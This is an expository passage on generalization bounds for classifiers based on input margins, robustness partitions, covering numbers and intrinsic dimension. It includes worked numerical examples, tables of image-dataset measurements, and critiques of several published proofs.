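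This count is often too pessimistic. A sample close to the boundary needs to be counted only if the boundary crosses its cell. If the cell also contains a training sample with a margin above γ, the prediction is constant on the whole cell. Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over the unit square and the boundary is the vertical line at 0.55. About 40 percent of the samples lie within 0.2 of the line, so the penalty is 40 points. But the line crosses only one column of the 8 × 8 grid, between 0.5 and 0.625, which contains about 12.5 percent of the samples. Counting only those samples reduces the penalty to 12.5 points and the whole bound from about 54 points to 26.

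A bound of this kind depends on how many margins are small, so the average margin can be misleading. Yan and colleagues encountered this problem with their earlier training method, which enlarged the average distance to the boundary. They show that for a linear classifier separating two classes of equal size, maximizing the average puts the boundary at right angles to the line between the class means. Samples far from the boundary influence its direction as much as nearby ones do, so the smallest margin can be smaller than necessary. Maximizing only the smallest margin would match the theorem better, but most training samples would then contribute nothing to the gradient, which the training procedure uses to adjust the weights.

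Pseudo-robustness also handles inputs that no finite number of balls can cover. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* applies it to networks that estimate the parameters of a statistical model from simulated data, where the inputs are unbounded. The exceptions are the samples that fall outside a large box. Because the box is fixed in advance, the paper can use Hoeffding's inequality to replace the observed share of exceptions with the probability of falling outside the box plus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which gives a bound before any data arrive. This replacement does not carry over directly to margins, because the region near the decision boundary depends on the trained classifier, so one has to count the exceptions after training.

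### When the margin is known only after training

Sokolić and colleagues state a corollary for a classifier that "achieves a classification margin γ" when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. The proof applies the theorem to cells whose size depends on γ, so it treats γ as fixed in advance. If γ is fixed at 0.2 before training, the result holds, but only as a 5 percent limit on the probability that the classifier has both a margin above 0.2 and a gap above 13.5 points. If the algorithm reaches such a margin on only one training set in ten, the bound could fail on half of those sets.

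In practice, γ comes from the trained network, so cells sized to match it depend on the training samples. Xu and Mannor's bound that holds for all K at once, described in the previous section, allows for this dependence and gives 14.2 points in the example.

A list of margins does slightly better than a list of all possible values of K, because most values of K do not correspond to any grid. For each m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let γₘ = √2/m, the diagonal of a small square in the m × m grid. Apply the theorem to that grid with failure probability δ/(m(m + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so by the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every m for which all training samples have margins above γₘ:

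gap ≤ √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(m(m + 1)/δ)) / n), where K = 2m².

After training, one takes the smallest such m. For a margin just above 0.2, that is again m = 8, and the bound rises from 13.5 to 13.9 points. The same correction applies to the sharper bound for classifiers without training errors. The table gives the results for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| All margins above | Grid | K | Gap, margin fixed in advance | Gap, margin measured after training | Expected error if the training error is 0, margin measured after training |
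|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 × 4 | 32 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 8 × 8 | 128 | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 15 × 15 | 450 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.032 |
| 0.05 | 29 × 29 | 1,682 | 0.484 | 0.485 | 0.118 |
| 0.02 | 71 × 71 | 10,082 | vacuous | vacuous | 0.700 |

The list also makes it possible to choose γ after training when some samples lie near the boundary. If 2 percent of the samples have margins of 0.2 or less and 10 percent have margins of 0.4 or less, the bound is 15.9 points with γ = 0.2 and 17.5 points with γ = 0.4, so the smaller γ is better. The bound needs no separate correction for the number of exceptions, because the mismatch between cell frequencies and cell probabilities does not depend on that number.

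Bounds based on the output margin have the same difficulty and remedy. *Lecture 13* from the Indian Institute of Science uses a sequence of margins. Making the bound hold for every margin ρ up to a maximum r adds a term of √(ln log₂(2r/ρ)/n) and doubles the main term. *Margin-based error bound uniform in the margin*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, gives a bound that includes ln(8/(γδ)) to account for holding at every margin. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025), about classifiers that combine the votes of many simple rules, takes a union bound jointly over ranges of margins and error levels.

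For input margins, the spacing of the list matters more. If each margin on the list is half the previous one, rounding a measured margin down to the next entry can nearly halve it, which in k dimensions multiplies the number of cells by up to about 2ᵏ. Dividing by 1 + 1/k at each step is better, because rounding then multiplies the number of cells by at most about (1 + 1/k)ᵏ, which is less than e. This makes the list longer but has little effect on the bound. For k = 20, reaching a margin one tenth of the first takes about 48 steps, which adds roughly 15 to a numerator that already contains 2K ln 2.

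The theorem's bound is loose enough to make the correction unnecessary. As the previous section showed, the mismatch term is at most M times the largest excess over any set of cells, and this excess reaches t with probability at most 2ᴷ exp(−2nt²). Setting t equal to the theorem's original square root makes this probability δ⁴/8ᴷ. Summing over a list with one partition for each K gives at most δ⁴/7, which is less than δ. The original formula therefore holds for all partitions on the list at once, without an added logarithm. The corollary of Sokolić and colleagues is correct for a measured margin too, even though their proof covers only a fixed one.

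The measured margins must still be lower limits on the true margins. Yan and colleagues estimate margins by searching for small perturbations, and argue that strong attacks find perturbations close to the smallest possible size. But any error in such an estimate makes it too large. If the smallest perturbation found has size 0.2 and the true margin is 0.1, the bound should use 450 cells instead of 128, which weakens the guarantee on the gap from 13.9 to 25.3 points.

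## What the argument assumes about the decision boundary

The bound applies only if the decision boundary is at least a distance γ from every training sample. The proof does not show that a trained classifier will meet this condition, and whether it can be met depends mostly on the data.

### A strip almost free of data

The strip is the set of inputs within γ of the decision boundary. A classifier has a margin above γ only if no training sample lies in its strip. If the boundary is fixed before the samples are drawn, and a new sample falls in the strip with probability p, then all n training samples avoid the strip with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.001, this probability is about 1 in 22,000. For the strip to have even a 5 percent chance of being empty, p must be at most 0.0003, or 0.00006 with 50,000 samples. The margin can therefore stay the same as the training set grows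 only if there is a region between the classes that contains almost no data.

Training can place the boundary in gaps between the samples, so the formula does not apply to a learned boundary. The cells from the previous section still show that the margin can be wide only where the data are sparse. Suppose 10,000 training samples lie in the unit square and all have a margin above 0.2. A 15 × 15 grid divides the square into small squares with a diagonal of less than 0.1. If a small square contains any point within 0.1 of the boundary, it cannot contain a training sample, because that sample would lie within 0.2 of the boundary. There are 2²²⁵ sets of small squares, so by the union bound used earlier for empty cells, the empty squares have a total probability of at most (225 ln 2 + ln 20)/10,000, or 1.6 percent, with probability at least 95 percent.

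### How far apart the classes are

If a classifier correctly labels two training samples that have different labels and are a distance r apart, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them. That point is within r/2 of one of them, so the smaller of their margins is at most r/2. For every classifier that fits all the training labels, γ is therefore at most half the distance between the closest pair of samples with different labels, and the nearest-neighbour rule reaches this limit.

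Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove a similar result for whole classes instead of training samples. They assume that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier gives an input one score per class, equal to its distance to the nearest member of that class divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. A member of class A has score 0 for A and at least 2 for every other class. Moving it by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so A still has the lowest score. The classifier is therefore correct on every possible input and on every perturbation smaller than r. This is an existence result, since the classifier uses the full set of possible members of each class, which no one knows in practice.

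Yang and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, SVHN of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet of photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

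| Data | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Average distance, true labels | Average distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

For CIFAR-10, a classifier that fits every true label can therefore have a margin of up to 0.106 in this distance. Trained networks can have much smaller margins. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the standard way, and it classified 93.81 percent of test images correctly, but none of them after perturbations of at most 0.031.

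The true-label distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few images. One SVHN image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another is clearly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated photographs labelled both cat and dog, and two very noisy images. No classifier can fit both labels of a duplicated image. Under Xu and Mannor's definition of the margin, which requires only a constant prediction, such a duplicate causes one training error but need not reduce the margin.

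These measurements cover only particular images, and the underlying distributions could still contain closer pairs, though the test images suggest that such pairs are rare. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was within 0.212 of a training image with a different label. By the (1 − p)ⁿ formula, the probability that a new image is that close to one is at most 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

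*OCCAM* (2024) provides more recent support. It finds only four duplicates with different labels among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It also finds that images of different classes are typically separated when each image is represented by features from a trained network. However, a network can stretch or shrink the distance between two images, so distances between their features do not measure input margins.

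Even when classes are separated, a new sample may not be near any training sample of its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a sample can be far from every other class and also far from the rest of its own. Such a sample probably falls into a cell without training samples, where the margin does not constrain the prediction.

### What random labels do to the limit

Random labels reduce the smallest distance in all four collections, so the largest possible margin distinguishes true labels from random ones. But for CIFAR-10 this margin only falls from 0.106 to about 0.063, and the average distance barely changes. The nearest-neighbour rule can therefore memorize 50,000 random labels with a margin of about 0.063 and still be wrong on 90 percent of new images. Since memorization is possible with a positive margin, the relevant quantity is the size of the margin relative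 to the distances between samples.

The random labels also show how far apart CIFAR-10 images are regardless of class. Any two images closer than 0.125 must have received the same random label, which happens by chance for one pair in ten. If 100 million cells narrower than 0.125 covered the possible images, we would expect at least 12 of the 1.25 billion pairs formed by the 50,000 training images to share a cell, and it is very unlikely that all of them would have matching labels. Covering the images therefore takes more than 100 million cells, even before splitting them by label.

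A classifier that fits all the true labels cannot have a margin above 0.106, so its cells must be narrower than 0.125. With K above 100 million and n = 50,000, the theorem's bound on the gap exceeds 50, and any bound above 1 is vacuous. Even the largest possible margin on CIFAR-10 in this distance is therefore too small to give a useful bound. Two ways around this limit are to treat some samples as exceptions, which allows a larger γ, and to ignore inputs that cannot occur.

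Networks trained on random labels also differ internally from those trained on true labels. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares how differently a network's hidden units respond to different ImageNet classes. Training on true labels increased these differences greatly, while an Inception network trained on random labels stayed close to its untrained state. The contrast is much clearer than in the distances between CIFAR-10 images, but the theorem needs distances between inputs rather than differences in hidden units.

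### Data without a gap

If the classes touch, the strict version of the bound fails even on very easy problems. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with class A below 0.5 and class B above it. With 10,000 samples, the closest samples on either side of 0.5 are about 0.0002 apart on average, so the margin is at most about 0.0001. Covering the interval with cells of that width takes about 10,000 cells, or 20,000 after splitting by label, which makes the bound vacuous. Yet a threshold halfway between those two samples misclassifies only about one new input in 20,000 on average.

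Pseudo-robustness helps here, because it treats samples in the strip as exceptions and lets γ be larger than the smallest margin. A wide strip contains many exceptions, while a narrow one requires many cells. Suppose that the share of samples in the strip is cγ and that the number of cells is K = Cγ^(−d), as when the inputs fill a d-dimensional region. Leaving out the small δ term, the bound is

gap ≤ cγ + √(2C ln 2 / (γᵈn)).

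The first term grows with γ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best γ satisfies

γ^((d+2)/2) = (d/(2c)) √(2C ln 2 / n).

The best γ is thus proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)). At this γ, the second term is 2/d times the first, so the whole bound also shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)).

For example, let the inputs be uniform on the unit square, with a vertical boundary near the middle, two classes and δ = 0.05. The strip contains a fraction 2γ of the inputs. For n = 10,000, the best choice is a 13 × 13 grid with γ ≈ 0.109, and the bound is 43.5 percentage points. For n = 1,000,000, the best choice is a 41 × 41 grid, and the bound is 13.7 points. Using 100 times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of about 3.2, or 100^(1/4), as the formula predicts for d = 2. Counting only samples whose cells the boundary crosses, as in the previous section, improves the constant but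 not the rate.

In higher dimensions, the rate is very slow. If the data have intrinsic dimension k, then k replaces d in the exponent. At k = 20, halving the bound takes 2²² (about four million) times as many samples.

The rate improves if the data thin out near the boundary. If the share of samples in the strip is proportional to γ^α, the same calculation gives a bound proportional to n^(−α/(2α+d)). With α = 1, this is the rate just derived. As α grows, the exponent approaches −1/2, its value for a fixed margin with a gap in the data.

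The bound also improves somewhat for a classifier without training errors. Its errors on new samples can occur only in empty cells or in cells that the boundary crosses. The empty cells have total probability of order K/n, and the crossed cells lie within the strip. If the strip has probability cγ, the expected error is at most of order γ + γ^(−d)/n. This bound is smallest when γ is proportional to n^(−1/(d+1)), and it then shrinks at the same rate. In two dimensions, the exponent improves from −1/4 to −1/3.

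### Only inputs that can occur count

Xu and Mannor count changes of prediction only at possible inputs, and Sokolić and colleagues likewise define the margin by a ball that contains only points of the input space. A boundary close to a sample therefore does no harm if it lies in a direction where there are no possible inputs. The argument so far has ignored this restriction and treated every point near a sample as an input.

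Suppose all inputs lie on a horizontal line segment of length 1 in the plane. The classifier predicts A on the left half and B on the right half, but swaps these predictions at all points more than 0.001 above the segment. Every sample is within about 0.001 of a point with a different prediction. But no input can lie above the segment, so only the change in prediction at the midpoint matters. If all 10,000 samples are more than 0.2 from the midpoint, five pieces of length 0.2 are enough, giving K = 10 and a bound of 4.5 percentage points at δ = 0.05. If points off the segment counted as inputs, the margin would be about 0.001 and the bound about 53 percentage points.

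This also changes the limit that class separation places on margins. If no possible input lies between two samples a distance r apart, the midpoint between them does not count toward the margin, and both samples can have margins of nearly r instead of r/2. The larger margins greatly reduce the number of cells. Partly for this reason, the calculation for CIFAR-10 does not rule out a useful bound based on possible images alone.

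It is hard to decide which inputs are possible. The set must be fixed before training and must contain every input that new data can produce, except for inputs whose total probability is small and can be added to the bound. If camera noise can change every pixel independently, photographs fill a region with as many dimensions as there are pixel values, and images with small random changes are also possible inputs. Choosing a smaller set gives a larger margin and fewer cells, but the guarantee then depends on that choice being correct.

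### No smoothness away from the samples

The theorem does not require a smooth or simple boundary. In the two-dimensional example with one class to the left of 0.3 and the other to the right of 0.7, suppose the classifier predicts the left class up to 0.4, the right class beyond 0.6, and a checkerboard of a million squares of alternating class in the band between. All samples still have margins above 0.1, and the bound for that margin is 25.1 percentage points, the same as for a straight boundary. The checkerboard causes no errors because no data fall in the band.

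The scores can also change sharply within γ of a sample, provided the same class keeps the highest score, because the 0-1 loss depends only on the prediction. This requirement is weaker than the one in Yang and colleagues' existence proof, where the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r near the data. A Lipschitz condition is a convenient way to guarantee a margin, but it isn't necessary.

This generality makes the bound loose. A theory that limited how often the decision boundary could bend might require far fewer samples, but it would apply to fewer classifiers.

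### A version that assumes steadily falling scores

Some later bounds add conditions on the classifier. To get a bound that connects input margins to output margins through the network's weights, *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020) replaces the 0-1 loss with the ramp loss. The ramp loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and falls linearly to 0 as the output margin rises from 0 to a chosen level τ. A correct prediction with an output margin below τ therefore still has a positive loss, and a constant prediction within a cell is no longer enough to make ε = 0.

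Their bound is for a network with L layers that uses ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ max(0, 1 − u/τ) + √((2(C/ρ)ᵏ ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n),

where u = w · σ₁σ₂⋯σ_(L−1) · v.

Here (C/ρ)ᵏ is the number of balls of radius ρ that cover the samples, and v is the smallest input margin of any point in a ball that contains a training sample. Each σᵢ is the smallest singular value of layer i's weight matrix, the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and w is the smallest distance between two of them. The product u is supposed to be a lower limit on the output margin of correctly classified points in those balls. If u is at least τ, the ramp loss of those points is 0, and so is the first term.

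Wen and colleagues get from v to u by following the straight line from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary. The output margin is 0 at the boundary, so its value at the input equals the total change along the line. If the margin only falls on the way to the boundary, the changes cannot cancel, and the total is the average steepness times the distance. Wen and colleagues therefore assume that the margin falls monotonically, and describe this as a regularity condition that rules out unwanted oscillation.

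A simple function violates this assumption. Let the input be a single number x, and let class B always have score 0. The score for class A is x up to x = 0.5, then 1 − x up to x = 0.99, and x − 0.98 after that. The prediction changes only at x = 0, so a class A sample at x = 0.99 has an input margin of 0.99, but its output margin is only 0.01. On the way to the boundary, the output margin rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0. Multiplying steepness by distance gives 0.99, which is 99 times the actual output margin. A ReLU network can compute this function, and ordinary training does not rule it out. Xu and Mannor's bound for the 0-1 loss can handle it because the prediction is constant between 0 and 0.99.

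Even with the assumption, u is not always a lower limit on the output margin. Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and three hidden units, max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁) and max(0, x₂). Class A has the score 0.01 · max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), and class B has 0.01 · max(0, −x₁). From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the nearest boundary point is 1 away, at x₁ = 0, and the output margin falls steadily from 0.01 to 0 along the path to it. The first layer's smallest singular value is 1, and the two weight vectors of the last layer are about 1 apart, so the formula gives u ≈ 1. This value is a hundred times too large because the formula includes a large weight on the third hidden unit, which outputs zero along the entire path. The example disproves the step from input margin to output margin. The bound on the gap may still hold in many cases, but the proof does not establish it.

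Wen and colleagues also require a margin at every possible input, whereas Xu and Mannor require it only at the training samples. If the possible inputs form one connected region, then, apart from ties, only a classifier that always predicts the same class can meet the stronger condition, because any other classifier would have possible inputs arbitrarily close to its boundary. However, the stronger condition allows a cover with fewer balls. Each ball is centred on a possible input, so its radius can be the full margin without the prediction changing inside it. Xu and Mannor need balls of half that radius, and therefore about 2ᵏ times as many in k dimensions. Wen and colleagues use their bound mainly to decide which quantities to measure in experiments, and acknowledge that it may be loose.

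### Overlapping classes and the best possible classifier

Classes can also overlap, so that the same input can have different labels. No classifier can then avoid all errors. The best possible one, the Bayes classifier, predicts the most probable label for each input. Than and colleagues claim that robustness bounds are vacuous even for this classifier, because ε = 1 under every finite partition. As noted earlier, a partition into two cells that separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones is a counterexample. Their proof shows where the claim fails and how much of the objection still holds.

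The first problem is the definition of overlap. Than and colleagues say that classes overlap at a labelled sample if the largest margin any classifier could achieve there is 0. But they allow every measurable classifier, including those that always predict the same class. A classifier that labels everything "cat" is correct at every distance from a sample labelled "cat", so the largest margin there is infinite. The same is true for every other label, so the overlapping region is always empty. The theorem assumes that this region has positive probability, so it never applies.

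This is easy to repair by saying that classes overlap at an input if at least two labels have positive probability there. The next step of the proof takes two samples in the overlapping region that are very close together but have different labels. With the repaired definition, they can have the same input. The Bayes classifier makes a single prediction for that input, so it gets at most one of the two samples right. If it gets one right, the two losses differ by 1, and ε = 1 for any cell that contains both samples.

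The proof then divides the overlapping region into finitely many cells and applies the same argument to at least one of them. This assumes that some cell contains two such samples with different labels. No cell does in Xu and Mannor's construction, because it splits every cell by label.

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label is A with probability 0.9 below 0.5 and 0.1 above it, and B otherwise. The classes overlap everywhere. The Bayes classifier predicts A below 0.5 and B above it, with an expected error of 10 percent. Dividing the interval at 0.5 and splitting each half by label gives four cells. The predictions are all correct in two cells and all wrong in the other two, so K = 4 and ε = 0. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem bounds the gap between training and expected error at 3.4 percentage points. As n grows, the bound on the expected error approaches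 the true value of 10 percent, which Than and colleagues say such bounds cannot do.

This partition works because it divides the inputs exactly where the prediction changes. If the prediction changed at 0.55 instead, and the cells came from a regular grid of 25 intervals split by label, the interval from 0.52 to 0.56 would contain both predictions. With 10,000 samples, some would almost certainly fall into that interval, so ε would be 1 and the original bound would be vacuous. The objection is correct in this case, but overlapping classes are not the cause, since the same thing would happen if every label were certain. Pseudo-robustness also solves this problem, by treating the roughly 4 percent of samples in that interval as exceptions. The bound on the gap is then about 12.7 points, and it tends to 0 if the grid is made finer as the training set grows.

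The two cells "correct" and "wrong" give an even smaller bound for the Bayes classifier, 3.0 points at n = 10,000, however complicated its boundary is. But this classifier is fixed in advance, so robustness is unnecessary, and Hoeffding's inequality alone gives a bound of 1.4 points.

The objection is stronger for trained networks. Than and colleagues tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, dividing the input space into 10,000 cells around randomly chosen images. For every network, the training error plus their estimate of ε, a single number for the worst cell, exceeded 1, which made the bound vacuous. They partitioned only the inputs, so images of different classes could share a cell. Splitting the cells by ImageNet's 1,000 labels would remove that source of variation but give up to 10 million cells for about 1.28 million training images.

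## Covering numbers and the dimension of the data

In the two-dimensional example, 128 cells and 10,000 samples gave a useful bound. The number of cells grows so quickly with the input dimension that the same margin requires trillions of samples in ten dimensions.

### From two dimensions to ten

Suppose each input has ten features between 0 and 1 instead of two, but the class still depends only on the first, with the same decision boundary and a margin of 0.2. The diagonal of a ten-dimensional cube is √10 times its side, so cells with a diagonal of at most 0.2 require √10/0.2 ≈ 15.8 divisions per side, rounded up to 16. The grid then has 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, cells. With two classes, K ≈ 2.2 × 10¹², and the bound is vacuous until n exceeds about 3 × 10¹². The table repeats the calculation for other dimensions, with δ = 0.05.

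| Features, d | Divisions per side | K | Approximate n at which the bound falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 128 | 180 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,458 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 12 | 497,664 | 690,000 |
| 10 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 3.0 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 23 | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

A better partition would still leave the bound vacuous until n exceeds about 11 billion. No set of diameter 0.2 has a larger volume than a ball of radius 0.1, which in ten dimensions fills about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the unit cube, so every valid partition has at least 3.9 billion pieces.

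The task is no harder than before, since a threshold on the first feature still classifies every input correctly. The other nine features carry no information about the class, but the cover has to include every combination of their values. With 10,000 samples, at most 10,000 cells can contain data, yet the theorem's bound depends on all 2.2 trillion.

### Formulas for structured data

Real inputs rarely fill a cube. Sokolić and colleagues give covering numbers for three kinds of data with more structure.

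| Possible inputs | Covering number N(ρ) |
|---|---|
| A mixture of L Gaussian clusters, each varying in at most k directions | L(1 + 2/ρ)ᵏ |
| Combinations of k patterns from a dictionary of L (sparse signals) | (L choose k) · (1 + 2/ρ)ᵏ |
| A regular k-dimensional surface, or manifold | (C/ρ)ᵏ |

The factor (1 + 2/ρ)ᵏ is an upper bound on the number of balls of radius ρ needed to cover a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. To prove this, we pick points in the unit ball that are more than ρ apart until no more fit. Every other point is then within ρ of a chosen one, so balls of radius ρ around the chosen points cover the unit ball. Balls of radius ρ/2 around the same points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ρ/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most ((1 + ρ/2)/(ρ/2))ᵏ = (1 + 2/ρ)ᵏ chosen points.

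A Gaussian distribution is unbounded, so no finite number of balls covers it. The formula for Gaussian clusters therefore applies only to inputs that have been scaled or truncated to have norm at most 1.

For ρ = 0.1 and k = 5, the common factor is 21⁵, or about 4.1 million. Covering ten clusters takes about 41 million balls. Covering sparse signals from a dictionary of 1,000 patterns takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹, because there are about 8.3 trillion ways to choose five patterns. None of the formulas includes the number of features, d.

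### The bound for a manifold

Let Y be the number of classes. Setting ρ = γ/2 in the manifold formula gives K = Y(2C/γ)ᵏ cells. Substituting this into the theorem, and using the fact that √(a + b) is at most √a + √b, gives the corollary of Sokolić and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √(Y · 2^(k+1) · Cᵏ · ln 2 / (γᵏn)) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The first term depends on γ and n only through the product γᵏn, so if the margin is halved, keeping the term the same size takes 2ᵏ times as many samples. Halving the bound at a fixed margin takes only four times as many.

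The constant C matters as much as the margin, because the formula also raises it to the power k. In the ten-dimensional cube with ρ = 0.1, the volume argument and the grid show that C lies between 0.91 and 1.6. These two values differ by less than a factor of two, but they change K by a factor of 280.

C also depends on the size of the manifold and on how it folds. For a curve, k = 1 and C is at most about half the length. But a curve can wind through the ten-dimensional cube and pass within 0.01 of every point. Covering such a curve takes at least 1.5 billion cells of diameter 0.2, because the cells must cover the whole cube once each is enlarged by 0.01. A small intrinsic dimension therefore guarantees few cells only if C is also small.

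### How many dimensions images have

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated k from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. In k dimensions, the number of samples within a distance r grows like rᵏ. The 20th-nearest neighbour is about twice as far away as the 10th if k = 1, but only about 3.5 percent farther if k = 20. A standard maximum-likelihood formula turns these distance ratios into an estimate of k. The ranges below come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours.

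| Data | Features per image | Estimate of k by Pope and colleagues | Factor by which halving γ multiplies n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 128 to 8,192 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 8,192 to 67 million |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 67 million to 8.8 trillion |

Pope and colleagues tested the method on images from a generator network that builds each image from 128 input numbers. When they fixed all but ten of these inputs at zero, k could not exceed 10, and the estimates were close to 10. They also trained networks to tell two dog breeds apart in generated images. The networks needed more samples to reach a given test error as the number of free inputs rose from 16 to 128, but changing the image size made little difference. These results agree with a bound that depends on k and not on d, though they do not show that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with k.

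Some newer estimates, made with diffusion models (networks trained to remove noise from data), are much higher. Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds*, proved that when a noisy image is very close to the manifold, an ideal diffusion model moves it in a direction almost perpendicular to the manifold. They add noise to one image many times, collect these directions, and estimate the manifold's dimension by counting the dimensions in which the directions barely vary. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites their MNIST estimates, including 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the nearest-neighbour estimates as severely too low.

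Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, found that estimates of intrinsic dimension can be too low when samples differ in overall size, much as photographs differ in contrast. On 70-dimensional data generated this way, an established estimator that combines distances and angles returned 22.8, and their corrected version returned 66.7. On ImageNet photographs of koalas, their methods gave estimates between 21 and 45, but normalizing the contrast raised two of them to about 70.

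High estimates can be wrong too. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to the MNIST digit 1 and got values from 7.9 to 84.7. The estimator that returned 84.7 also returned 25.7 for pictures of a sculpted face that vary only in two camera angles and the lighting, so the answer should be 3. The diffusion method can also be wrong, because Stanczuk and colleagues assume that the data lie exactly on a manifold and that the noise is small compared with the manifold's curvature. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) concludes from similar measurements that real data may not obey one global limit on intrinsic dimension, so there may be no single correct k.

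Even with the low estimates of k, the bound is not useful for photographs. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, it falls below 1 only if (2C/γ)ᵏ is below about 3,600. This requires γ > 1.06C if k = 13 and γ > 1.46C if k = 26. For a flat k-dimensional ball, C is at least the radius, so the margin would have to be larger than the radius of the entire data set. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and k = 7, a margin above 0.6C is enough to bring the bound below 1, but not enough to make it small.

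### Why the dependence cannot be removed

A better proof could improve the constants, but no proof can remove the dependence on the number of cells for every distribution. Suppose there are P inputs, all more than 2γ apart, each with probability 1/P and a label fixed by one coin flip before training. The nearest-neighbour rule makes no training errors and, as shown earlier, has a margin above γ on inputs this far apart.

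A new sample falls on an input that is missing from the training set with probability (1 − 1/P)ⁿ. Its label is then an independent coin flip, and every algorithm is wrong half the time. The expected test error, averaged over the coin flips, is therefore

½(1 − 1/P)ⁿ.

This is about 45 percent for n = P/10, 18 percent for n = P and 0.3 percent for n = 5P. The argument does not require random labels, because at least one fixed labelling must give an error at least as large as the average.

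P can be exponential in the dimension. In the ten-dimensional cube, the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points whose coordinates are all 0, 0.5 or 1 are at least 0.5 apart. With 10,000 samples, the nearest-neighbour rule has zero training error, a margin above 0.2 and an expected test error of 42 percent. Xu and Mannor count changes of prediction only at possible inputs, so under their definition the points need only be more than 0.2 apart. A spacing of 0.25 gives about 9.8 million points (5¹⁰) and an expected test error of 49.95 percent.

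If these P points are the only possible inputs, then K = 2P, and the bound for classifiers without training errors, (K ln 2)/n, becomes about 1.39P/n. A harder distribution gives all but one of the points a probability of 1/(n + 1) each and the last point the remaining probability. For n ≥ P, the expected error is then about P/(2en), or 0.18P/n. The bound is therefore within a factor of about eight of the error that every algorithm must incur on some distributions.

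The labels of photographs are not random, so networks may need far fewer samples to learn them. But a bound can reflect this only if it uses some property of the data or the classifier besides the margin and the number of cells.

### Lipschitz classifiers in metric spaces

Von Luxburg and Bousquet reached similar limits in 2004 with a different method. They studied classification in a metric space, where the only information about inputs is the distance between them. According to *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026), they allow every bounded function whose Lipschitz constant is below some threshold and use the inverse of that constant as the margin.

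The nearest-neighbour rule belongs to this family. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) credits von Luxburg and Bousquet with the observation that the rule amounts to extending the labels +1 and −1 from the samples to a Lipschitz function on the whole space. One such function takes the distance to the nearest negative sample, subtracts the distance to the nearest positive one, and divides the result by 2γ. Its sign is the nearest-neighbour prediction, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/γ. If samples with different labels are at least 2γ apart, the function is at least 1 at every positive sample and at most −1 at every negative one.

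Their analysis uses the Rademacher average, which measures how closely the functions in a set can follow random labels of +1 and −1 on n samples. For functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on a space of diameter Δ, *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) restates their limit on this average. For any ε > 0, it is at most

2ε + (4√2/√n) ∫ √(N(u/4) · ln(2⌈2Δ/u⌉ + 1)) du, with u running from ε/4 to 2Δ.

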